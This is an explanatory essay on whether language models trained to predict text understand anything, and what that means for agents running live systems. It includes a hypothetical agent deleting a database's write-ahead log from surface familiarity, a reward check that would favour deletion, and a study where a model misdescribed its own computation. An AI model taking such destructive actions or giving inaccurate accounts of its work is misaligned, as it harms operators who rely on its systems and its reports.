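# Pattern Recognition, Understanding and the Reliability of Language-Model Agents in Operations

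## What is a next-token predictor, and how does it become an agent?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. So do agents, in which other software runs the model's output as a command and returns the result as more text, and the model then produces another command. Companies now give agents routine work on live systems, from running servers to answering customers. How far anyone should trust agents with this work depends partly on whether the old complaint that a program built to predict text is only ever predicting text is right.

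Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, collects slogans that express this complaint, including "glorified autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots". In Lin's view, they treat one real feature of the technology as a description of the whole. It is important to understand that feature precisely before arguing about whether the slogans exaggerate it.

### Tokens, probabilities and the log loss

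The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives "apple" as one token and "un", "believ", "able" as three. Before training starts, an algorithm builds a fixed vocabulary out of character sequences that occur often in a large body of text. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token then becomes a number, and the model works only with these numbers. Until recently, models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because their input was the numbers for a few chunks of the word, not its letters.

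Write the tokens of a text as $x_1, \dots, x_T$. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts. The factorisation is exact, and every probability distribution over texts can be written this way, including the distribution of texts that a careful expert would write. Producing one token at a time therefore does not by itself limit quality. Any limit must come from the data, the training objective or the network.

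Training starts by cutting text into pairs. BorisTheBrave (2026), in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, uses the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", which yields the pair "The" and "cat", then "The cat" and "sat", and so on. For each pair the model receives the first part and returns a distribution, and the training program changes the weights slightly so that the right token's probability goes up. It repeats this tens of trillions of times. The quantity it pushes down is the log loss, also known as cross-entropy:

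$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The loss at a given position is 0.11 if the model gave the real next token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of 0.01. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe the adjustment of the model's weights as repeated blame assignment. A procedure called backpropagation computes each weight's share of the error, and training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

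Suppose a model receives the operational prompt "Disk on server db-2 is 97% full. The next step is to" and only five tokens have any chance of coming next. The numbers are invented. The last two columns show how the probabilities change with a setting called temperature, explained below.

| Next token | Probability | Loss if this is the real next token | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
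| check | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| delete | 0.22 | 1.51 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| free | 0.14 | 1.97 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| restart | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| expand | 0.06 | 2.81 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The log loss is lowest, on average, when a model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose there are only two continuations, and 70% of the texts that resemble this prompt go on with "check" and 30% with "delete". A model that gives "check" the probability $q$ has an average loss of $-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$. This is lowest, at 0.61, when $q$ is 0.7, and rises to 1.39 when $q$ is 0.99. The log loss therefore penalises overconfidence, which is a point in its favour. But the best achievable predictor reproduces what people tend to write about full disks, and the formula doesn't refer to db-2. If deleting files would ruin this server, that affects the loss only to the extent that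 the preceding text gives a sign of it and the people who wrote the training data responded to such signs.

A distribution is not yet a text, so a separate rule has to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest one every time, which Barolo notes makes for dull and repetitive prose. Most systems draw at random instead, after reshaping the distribution: they raise each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescale so that the total is one again. The number $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau=1$ the model in the example would begin with "delete" in about 22 runs out of 100, from the same prompt and with the same weights. At $\tau=0.5$ it would do so in about 16. The drawn token joins the input, and the next distribution depends on it, so after "delete" the likely continuations are things one deletes. (During training the input always holds the real text, whatever the model would have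 picked. In use it holds the model's own earlier output.)

### What post-training changes

A model with only this training is a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* demonstrates this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Asked who was president in 1880, GPT-2 continues with made-up details about that person, in the vocabulary of a political history textbook. This is a reasonable guess about how a document would continue, since such a fragment in a book is more likely to be followed by more history than by just a name.

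Developers therefore continue with post-training. One form of post-training, instruction tuning, trains the model on curated pairs of an instruction and a good response. The objective is still the log loss, so an instruction-tuned model remains a next-token predictor in the strict sense, but it now predicts the text of a good assistant's reply.

Preference training departs from that. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the common version a second model learns to give a response $y$ a score $r(y)$, such that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))})$. The language model's weights then move towards responses with high scores. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the learned score with a test. The model writes a complete attempt $y$ at a task $x$, a program checks the outcome (the code passes its tests,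 the sum is right) and returns a reward $R$. Training maximises the expected reward, and in the basic method the weights move in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big]$$

This stage of training uses the same log-probabilities as pretraining, but for tokens the model itself produced instead of tokens that somebody once wrote. It raises the probability of the model's tokens in proportion to how well the whole attempt turned out, and the formula does not specify a correct next token.

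Downes (2026), in a short notice on his website, quotes Garrin McGoldrick's comparison of two chess systems that each take a position and return a move. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other chooses the move most likely to win, and it learns from games it generates through its own exploration as well as from grandmasters' games. McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second system a next-move predictor, and Downes finds the argument convincing.

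The argument is convincing about the training objective. A system trained to imitate grandmasters is rewarded for reproducing their typical blunders, while a system trained to win is not. The second system still predicts something, namely wins, but dismissing a model as a "next-token predictor" relies on the idea that it predicts what people do, not what works. The phrase accurately describes the output step of every current model, but it describes all of the training only for a base model or one that has had only instruction tuning added.

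The comparison with chess programs makes language models look better than they are, though, for two reasons. First, a chess game always ends with a clear result, while a refund decision or a server repair may have no test that captures everything that matters. A checker that measured only free disk space, for example, would give "delete" a high reward. Second, reinforcement learning on a language model starts from the base model's tendencies. The expectation in the formula is taken over the model's own attempts, so a good solution that the model almost never produces is almost never rewarded.

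As Lin stresses, post-training updates the same weights that hold the knowledge and skill from pretraining. It does not add a separate layer on top of the model. After post-training, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use, however long the conversation.

### The agent loop

Liu defines an agent by a small equation, agent = model + harness, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use practically the same one. The harness is ordinary software around the model. With the full disk as the task, the loop runs like this:

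1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive. It contains standing instructions (keep the servers running, ask before deleting customer data), descriptions of the available tools, and the alert about db-2.
2. The model generates tokens, some of which form a tool call, a request in a fixed format. Say it requests a list of the largest folders on the disk. So far nothing has happened on the server, because the call is only text.
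3. The harness recognises the call, checks it against whatever permissions the operator has set, runs it, and appends the output to the context. The output shows that one folder full of log files takes up 71% of the disk.
4. The model generates again, now from the longer context. Its next call might delete the older log files, or it might look up which program writes them.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, the harness reaches a limit on time or steps, or a person intervenes.

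Every pass through the model is still next-token prediction, but the loop as a whole acts as a controller, because the model's text has effects that are reported back to it as text. Lin argues that claims about capability and risk should therefore specify the deployed system, including its tools and settings, and not just the pretraining objective. His example is GeneGPT, an early system that gave a language model access to genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This compares one system with several different models, so the gap is not a clean measure of what the tools added. Liu reports closer comparisons from mathematics. On one problem about matroids, GPT-5.6 Sol in its strongest web setting gave an incomplete answer. The same model found a counterexample in just under five hours when run inside Rethlas,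 a harness that sends each draft proof to a separate checking agent. These are selected successes reported by someone who works on such systems, but they show the harness making a difference with the model held roughly constant.

According to Van Duijn and colleagues, a harness also writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls tools and keeps track of state. Liu adds memory files, a protected workspace for running programs, written procedures for particular jobs, and the coordination of several agents. Liu argues that all of these serve one function, which is to give the model at each step everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

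The context is the model's only source of information about the case at hand. The weights hold compressed information from the training text, possibly including a great deal about disks and databases in general, but they hold nothing about db-2 this morning. A colleague may have started on a fix ten minutes ago, the 97% figure may be an hour old, and an earlier command may have failed without an error message. None of this reaches the model unless a tool call fetches it or the harness supplies it. The model can use notes from previous sessions only if the harness stores them and puts them back into the context.

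A model can make poor use of information even when it is in the context. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Barolo reports that performance drops as the window fills up and that material in the middle gets less weight than material at either end. Because the window is limited, the harness has to condense earlier steps on long jobs, and the agent loses any detail left out unless it looks it up again.

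The model returns a probability distribution for any input, even one that lacks the fact needed to choose the right action. It can stop to ask a person, but only if that continuation is more likely than the alternatives.

### Operations, and the claim about them

Operations means routine work on live systems and processes, such as running servers, serving customers, handling orders and keeping accounts. An agent that issues a refund, reschedules a delivery or restarts a service is doing operations, unlike a chatbot that drafts an email for someone to check or an agent that proves theorems. Writing software is a borderline case that counts as operations when the agent can change a system people are using. The individual steps tend to be easy, but the work is demanding because each action changes something other people rely on, some actions cannot be undone, and the right action often depends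 on a local fact that appears in no training text.

The full disk shows how this goes wrong. Many texts about full disks recommend deleting old logs, and the folder on db-2 contains files with "log" in their names. Suppose they belong to a write-ahead log, the record of recent changes that a database uses to recover after a crash, and have piled up because a backup copy of the database has stopped collecting them. Deleting them could damage the database beyond repair. An agent that deletes them because the situation looks familiar is pattern matching, which means its success depends on surface features that don't matter to the task. An agent that works out what the files are for, and would do so whatever the folder was called, understands the situation in the functional sense, because it can still tell what matters when the surface features change. Whether there is more to understanding than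 that is a separate dispute.

Barolo states the critics' position that language models have mapped the statistical distribution of human language without understanding any of it the way people do, and that one should expect confident hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements, where the training data are thin. Applied to agents, the claim is that training on text makes models good at recognising patterns but gives them only a weak grasp of what matters in a particular situation, so they go wrong when an unfamiliar case looks familiar. On this view, a model running as an agent on a live system then takes a wrong step with no sign of doubt.

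## Can a system trained to predict text come to understand anything?

People who argue about whether language models understand anything often mean different things by "understand". Some mean reference, which is connecting a word such as "db-2" with the actual machine and not just with other words. Others mean having a world model, an internal representation of a situation and how it changes that is good enough to predict what an action will do. Others mean stable competence, the functional sense from the last section, which a system has if it keeps getting things right when surface details change and the things that matter stay the same.

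A system can be directly connected to something without having a model of it, or the reverse. A script that deletes old files from db-2 every night directly changes the disk, but it contains no representation of what the files are for and will do the wrong thing as soon as that matters. A trainee in a flight simulator has a detailed model of an aircraft but no connection to it, because the aircraft doesn't exist.

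For operations, stable competence matters most. The company that runs db-2 wants the agent to leave the write-ahead log alone whatever name the folder has, and to go on clearing out real junk. A world model matters because it would explain such competence and give a reason to expect it in cases nobody has tried. An agent without one might still do well by having a very large stock of routines, but its competence would end where the routines end. Reference matters less here than the philosophical literature might suggest, because the harness supplies much of it. A tool call that names db-2 acts on db-2, and the result comes back into the context. (The connection can still fail in mundane ways, for example if the name now points to a different server.)

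Lin similarly separates functional from human-like understanding, and recommends asking which concrete tasks a system can reliably perform. This is good advice when the tasks can be listed, but it helps less with an agent on a live system, where the worrying case is usually one that nobody thought to list.

The term "world model" is loose. 蒋's (2026) overview of the field, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, reports a complaint by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, that the term has come to mean whatever current AI lacks. The article traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind uses a small model of external reality and of its own possible actions to try out alternatives before choosing one. Craik's version is the relevant one for agents because it includes the effects of their own actions.

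### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument that text prediction cannot produce understanding is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it is extremely good at statistics. After listening for long enough, it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. Then A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks B to build one and report back. The octopus can reply that this is a cool idea, because B has said such things before, but it doesn't know what rope or coconuts are. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only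 some sticks and asks for advice, and the octopus cannot give any useful help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs that each match an expression $e$ with a communicative intent $i$ about something outside language. They define understanding as recovering $i$ from $e$. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation, however much text it is trained on, because text contains only the expressions.

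This is hard to fault as an argument about reference, at least if one accepts the definition, but it doesn't carry over to world models. The octopus fails with the catapult for two separate reasons. It has never come across a coconut, and it has never received any information about how ropes, levers and projectiles behave. A library contains that information, unlike the chat between two islanders, so someone who had only ever read about catapults might well notice that the arm in A's plans was too short. Bender and Koller got nonsense when they gave the bear message to GPT-2. Current assistants give sensible enough advice about bears, which the octopus story gave no reason to expect.

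Their second example, which is closer to operations, is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. They think this would be unreasonable to expect, since the code alone doesn't show what running it does. They also allow that a system could learn meaning if its training data included some form of grounding. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks provides this for code, because the training depends on what happens when a program runs. The premise that models are trained on form alone is therefore true of base models, but for code, at least, it is no longer true of the models that companies run as agents. It is closer to true for refund decisions, which are harder to check.

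A year later Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They used "stochastic parrot" to describe a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". As Lin points out, this description was one part of a broad critique of the models' scale, the origin of their data and the harm that synthetic text can do. People only later treated it as a complete account of what the models are.

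The paper also argues that people are so used to inferring a speaker's intent from words that they find coherence in a text whether or not any intent lies behind it. This point has held up better than the slogan. Someone who reads an agent's account of why it deleted a folder, for example, could find the account coherent even if no intent lay behind it.

The claim that language models stitch together existing text is wrong if taken literally. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026), the notes to a public lecture for mathematicians, describes how Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, produced imitation English in 1948. He opened a book at random, read until he found the current word, and wrote down the word that came next. This method fails for longer sequences because even reasonable ones may never have been written before. Google had no result for "tickled an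 echidna" when Williamson wrote. A system that could only look up how earlier texts continued would soon find no match. Language models can continue such sequences, so they must generalise somehow, though this does not show that they generalise in the ways that matter.

### Predicting the consequences of an action

Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, objects on different grounds and is concerned more with actions than words. Brown University (2026) reports that he said at a lecture in April that hardly any of today's agents can predict what their actions will lead to, and that this might be dangerous. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him as saying that "the only way" to build a reliable agent is with a system that can predict the consequences of a sequence of actions.

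In September, speaking in Paris, he described language models as very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His most recent statement is from Seoul on 12 October 2026. As IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界* relays it from the Korea Herald, LeCun granted that language models excel in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and argued that most information in the real world is much harder to predict. (AMI Labs is working on the alternative, so he isn't a neutral party. He also has a separate argument about small errors multiplying over a long output.)

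The contrast he draws is easiest to see in symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ an action. In the design LeCun favours, a learned function $f$ predicts the next state, $\hat s_{t+1}=f(\hat s_t,a_t)$, and a planner tries out sequences of $H$ actions inside this model before carrying any of them out. It picks the sequence that minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} C(\hat s_{t+1})$$

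where $C$ measures how bad a state is. A language-model agent instead draws its next action from $p_\theta(a \mid \text{context})$. Nothing in the loop of the last section requires anyone or anything to work out what the action will do before the harness runs it.

This is a fair description of the architecture, but the model may still have information about consequences. Post-training may have made actions that turn out well more probable, so that knowledge of consequences affects the choice without a separate planning step. The model can also write out the likely effect of a command before issuing it. Only testing can show how good that information is. LeCun's examples in Seoul, robots that can do a task without training for it and cars that need no driver, are also quite different from operations work. Working with a database is closer to programming and mathematics, where he grants that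 language models do well. His argument is stronger for the parts of operations that are less like those fields, such as predicting how customers will react to a changed delivery date or how an overloaded group of servers will behave.

### What it takes to predict the next word

Williamson answers the parrot view with two examples. The first is an algebra book from 1909 that opens with a monkey called Genius, where a reader can only guess the next word statistically. The second is a proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*, cut off just before the name of a point. A mathematician can tell from the style alone that a symbol for some point must follow, but has to know some geometry and read the previous page to be almost certain which point it is. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction must have some sort of understanding.

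The proof does show that text prediction has no built-in ceiling below understanding, because there are tokens that one can only predict reliably by following the argument. It answers Bender and Koller on world models, though not on reference. (It helps that a point in a proof has no properties beyond what the proof and the axioms give it, whereas a server does.)

A predictor can be "very good" on average and still be useless on the tokens that Williamson's argument relies on, because training measures the average loss over all tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four points are candidates for the missing symbol in a proof. Spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of $\log 4 = 1.39$ at that token, and giving the right point 99% gives a loss of 0.01. If one token in a thousand is like this, a predictor that follows every proof has an average loss only 0.0014 lower than one that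 spreads its probability evenly on those tokens.

Training does reward that last 0.0014, and more so once the cheaper improvements have run out. Williamson describes the "scaling laws", an empirical regularity in which the loss falls predictably as models grow:

$$L(N,D)=L_\infty+AN^{-\alpha}+BD^{-\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training data, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. $L_\infty$ is the entropy of the text, the part of the loss that no predictor can remove. This formula also describes average loss, so it doesn't specify which predictions improve or how. Texts in which an unusual fact about one server determines the next word are rare, so they have little effect on the average.

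In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher of science Pietsch (2026) compares training to the experimental method, in which one varies a single circumstance and checks whether the outcome changes. A large corpus contains the same phrase in many slightly different contexts, and training adjusts the weights according to which of these differences change the next word. In the full-disk example, "delete the old logs" may follow in most texts, whatever the server's name, but not where "write-ahead" has appeared, so "write-ahead" is a difference that matters. Pietsch argues that a model thereby learns causal structure and definitions, which is more than interpolating between examples. The structure corresponds to the world provided that the training texts are well chosen.

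That proviso is serious because a corpus varies in its wording, and the people who wrote it weren't trying to isolate causes. If hardly anyone who writes about full disks mentions stalled backup copies, the training data contains very little evidence that they make a difference. Pietsch's account of how a model could gain causal knowledge from text is plausible, but it also predicts gaps wherever the texts don't vary in the right way.

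### What the training task fixes

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that going from "trained to predict tokens" to "merely predicts tokens" confuses levels, and that the same reasoning would make humans mere predictors too. He relies on predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong.

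| Level | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| Main learning rule | Predict the next sense-datum | Predict the next token |
| What the rule builds | World models and ordinary thinking | Structures that, Alexander thinks, probably amount to a world model |

A person doing a sum is just doing arithmetic. They aren't thinking about having children, even though evolution shaped their brain, and they don't feel like they are predicting anything. Alexander's direct evidence for the right-hand column is Anthropic's study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is itself a next-token task. The model represents quantities relevant to the line break along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and in effect compares them by rotating the curves, which is very different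 from checking which tokens often appear together.

I take the argument to succeed as a rebuttal: a training objective does not determine what kind of mechanism will satisfy it.

Alexander's comparison with the brain doesn't show that the mechanism is any good. It is also inexact at the point LeCun cares about, since a brain's predictions include the results of its own movements, while a base model only predicts text that somebody else wrote. One of Alexander's own illustrations also suggests a problem. Evolution shaped the human brain for reproduction, but a monk who takes a vow of celibacy is using his far outside the conditions in which it works as intended. By the same reasoning, structures that were very good at predicting documents about servers may misfire when their output is a command on a server.

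### Othello boards, taxi routes and planets

Researchers examine the internals of language models to find out what they have learned in training. Current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of earlier tokens, and the model computes next-token probabilities from the final layer's output. If training has produced a world model, it should show up in the intermediate vectors.

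The classic study is *Emergent World Representations* (2023), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on about 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of moves, with no rules and no picture of the board. The model's top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another model only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. It still predicted legal moves almost perfectly in games that began with the fourth.

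The team then trained probes, small separate classifiers, to read the state of each square from the network's vectors. The probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes trained on a network with random weights. A network can carry information that has no effect on its output, so the team also edited the vectors as if one disc had changed. The predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, with an average of about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 without the edit.

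This refutes the claim that sequence prediction can never produce a world model. But Othello is a favourable case, because the list of moves determines the board completely and random games cover the possible positions far more evenly than human play would.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) tested whether transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides had learned a consistent map. The models gave legal turns nearly every time. A model with a consistent map should also allow the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same junction with the same destination, and distinguish between the continuations possible from different junctions. The models did badly on both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them in physically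 impossible places. Forcing the model off its predicted route at around 1% of turns cut its success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

蒋 cites this result as a sign that language models have only verbal descriptions of journeys and no mental map. The study itself suggests a narrower explanation. A model trained on random walks through the same streets handled detours much better than one trained on efficient routes, although both learned only from sequences of tokens. The efficient routes contained no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Operations manuals and guides probably have a similar bias, since they mostly describe procedures that go to plan.

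In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and a partly different team trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did extremely accurately. Newton explained such orbits with a force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further on forces, then searched for the formula that best fitted its force predictions. The resulting formula was nonsensical and changed with the sample of solar systems. The model could predict orbits, but it hadn't learned a principle behind them that it could apply to a related task. Similarly, an agent that has seen thousands of successful database restarts could still be unable to judge whether a restart is safe.

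### Plans, sums and familiar names

These were small models in worlds that the researchers had built or mapped themselves. A commercial model is harder to study because nobody knows in advance what its world model ought to contain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing parts of the network with a stand-in made of "features", each of which responds to a more or less recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

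In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it then wrote to end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line ending in "green". So a system that outputs one token at a time can still plan, by representing a goal several tokens ahead and choosing the words in between to reach it. Planning a rhyme is much easier than planning a repair, though, because nothing outside the model can interfere with the rhyme.

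To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, the other worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the one. That was a good prediction of how a person would explain the sum, but it didn't match the model's computation. This is a concrete example of the risk that the parrots paper described, and it matters to anyone who reviews an agent's reasons after an incident. The sum was still correct, so a false explanation doesn't mean the method was bad.

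The finding most relevant to confident error concerns names. Features that lead this model to decline to answer were active by default, and "known entity" features switched them off. The name Michael Jordan activated the known-entity features, and the model answered that he plays basketball. The model declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but when the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features, it answered that he plays chess. The model made a similar error without any intervention when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named a famous one that he didn't write. His name seems to have been familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model didn't have the particular fact.

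Familiarity is a surface feature in the relevant sense. If the same mechanism operates in agents, the name of a common database program could make an agent less cautious on db-2 even though the model has no information about that server. Nobody has shown this, since the experiment covered people and facts, and only in one model. The method is also limited, because the researchers got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

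### Concepts that stay inside the model

The most extensive evidence so far is from July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal vectors that dispose a model to say a given word at some later point, whether or not it says the word now. For each layer $\ell$ they measured how a small change to the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ affects the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

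$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Applying $J_\ell$ to a vector and then running the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from the way one prompt happens to use it. The J-space is the part of the model's activity that a few of these word vectors can describe. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity vectors.

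Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer, but it is high on the list in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped it for "ant". If $V$ holds the two word vectors, $c=V^\dagger h$ gives the amount of each in $h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts, the edited vector is

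$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c)-c)$$

After the edit, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with one unstated step of this kind, such swaps redirected the answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers directly. This fits a process that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has, rather than an "ant" vector that simply contains some "6".

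Researchers have also tested how general such a concept is. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's plain-language summary, describes a swap of "France" for "China" that changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency. A single edit should not have changed all four if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. This example is much cleaner than the average result. Across the full set of countries, months, animals and number words, Gurnee and colleagues got the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were most common where the original concept had been only weakly present, so some may have occurred because the tool couldn't find the model's real representation.

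The J-space also matters more for some tasks than others. The team showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In a similar test with eleven passages in lines of fixed width, swapping the character count in the J-space changed the model's answer about the line's length but not where it broke the line. A model can therefore use the J-space representation of a fact for one task and not for another.

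In a further experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active word vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on the questions with an unstated step fell to near zero, while sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. When the removal changed a prediction on ordinary documents, the text stayed fluent and plausible but followed a generic expectation instead of the specifics of the passage. This is close to the pattern matching that critics say language models do all the time, but here it resulted from removing the word vectors.

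A good multiple-choice score is therefore also weak evidence of this kind of reasoning, since the model kept its score when it lost the reasoning. Removing the vectors reduced performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The written steps presumably made up for some of what the missing vectors would have contributed, which is a practical reason to let an agent write out intermediate results before it acts.

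The study found the J-space in a base model too, so text prediction is enough to produce it. Post-training changes its contents. When a user mentions taking a dose of medicine without realising it is dangerous, words such as "WARNING" show up in the post-trained model while it is still processing the message. In the base model they show up only once the reply begins.

These findings call for some caution, partly because Anthropic's researchers were studying the company's own models. The method finds only concepts that have a single-token name, which "write-ahead log" does not, and it lists active concepts without showing how they relate. A list with "backup", "log" and "delete" could reflect either the thought that one must not delete the log or the thought that one should. The division into flexible and automatic tasks is also partly circular, since the team suggests that one could define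 automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space.

### Partial and uneven world models

Text prediction can produce representations of what a text describes, and these can control what the model does. This counts against Bender and Koller's argument, if one extends it from reference to world models, and against the claim that language models are literally parrots. But the representations don't cover everything the model can talk about. The planet model predicted orbits without a usable law of force, and the taxi models gave good directions from an incoherent map. Claude used one concept to answer four different questions about France, but number words often failed the same test. On this evidence, whether a model has a world model depends on the subject and the use, and the answer for databases in general may differ from the answer for a database with a stalled backup.

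LeCun's formula helps distinguish two ways an agent can go wrong. It can have a poor $f$ and mispredict what deleting the folder will do, or it can have a good $f$ but the wrong $s_t$, because nothing in the context shows that the files belong to a write-ahead log. The Othello model never had the second problem, since the moves gave it the entire board. The problem is common on a live server, and a better understanding of databases won't solve it unless the agent also checks what the files are.

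Researchers can't yet use internal studies to predict which kind of processing a new case will get. Gurnee and colleagues state that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will go through the J-space. When a full-disk alert comes in, an agent that can explain well what a write-ahead log is might use that knowledge, or it might produce the usual next command for a full disk. For now, an operator has to find out from the outside, by changing the details of the case and checking whether the agent's action changes with them.

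## Do models still fail when a familiar pattern is changed?

An operator can test whether an agent understands the full-disk case in two ways. The first is to change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the folder's name, and see whether the agent still leaves the write-ahead log alone. The second is to keep the familiar appearance but change the fact that decides the case, such as by filling the folder with ordinary application logs, and see whether the agent now deletes them. An agent that never deletes anything passes the first test and fails the second, so the operator needs both. Researchers have run both kinds of test on language models for years, mostly with ciphers, school mathematics and riddles, where the right answer is usually beyond dispute.

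### What a lower score means

Suppose a model recognises a famous problem with probability $m$ and repeats the known answer. Otherwise it works the problem out, and succeeds with probability $r$. Its score on the famous version is

$$m+(1-m)\,r$$

With $m=0.8$ and $r=0.75$, that comes to 95%. If the problem is disguised so well that the model never recognises it, the score is $r$, or 75%. If the famous wording stays but one fact is changed so that the known answer is wrong, recognition lowers the score to $(1-m)\,r$, or 15%.

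The numbers are invented, but they show why people interpret such results so differently. The fall from 95% to 75% proves that recognition contributed to the first score, but not that the model can only match patterns, since it solved three quarters of the disguised problems with nothing to recognise. The 15% result is a real failure that would matter on a live server, even though the model could solve most of these problems if it didn't take the shortcut.

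A model's score can also fall because the altered problem is harder for anybody, the wording is ambiguous, or the sample is so small that the difference is noise. People make mistakes on altered problems too. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave 100 adults a mix of well-known riddles and versions with the trick taken out, and the adults got about one in five of the trick-free versions wrong. To show that models differ from people, a study therefore needs human scores on the same problems, which many studies lack. A steady score doesn't prove understanding either, because the developer may have trained the model on similar alterations.

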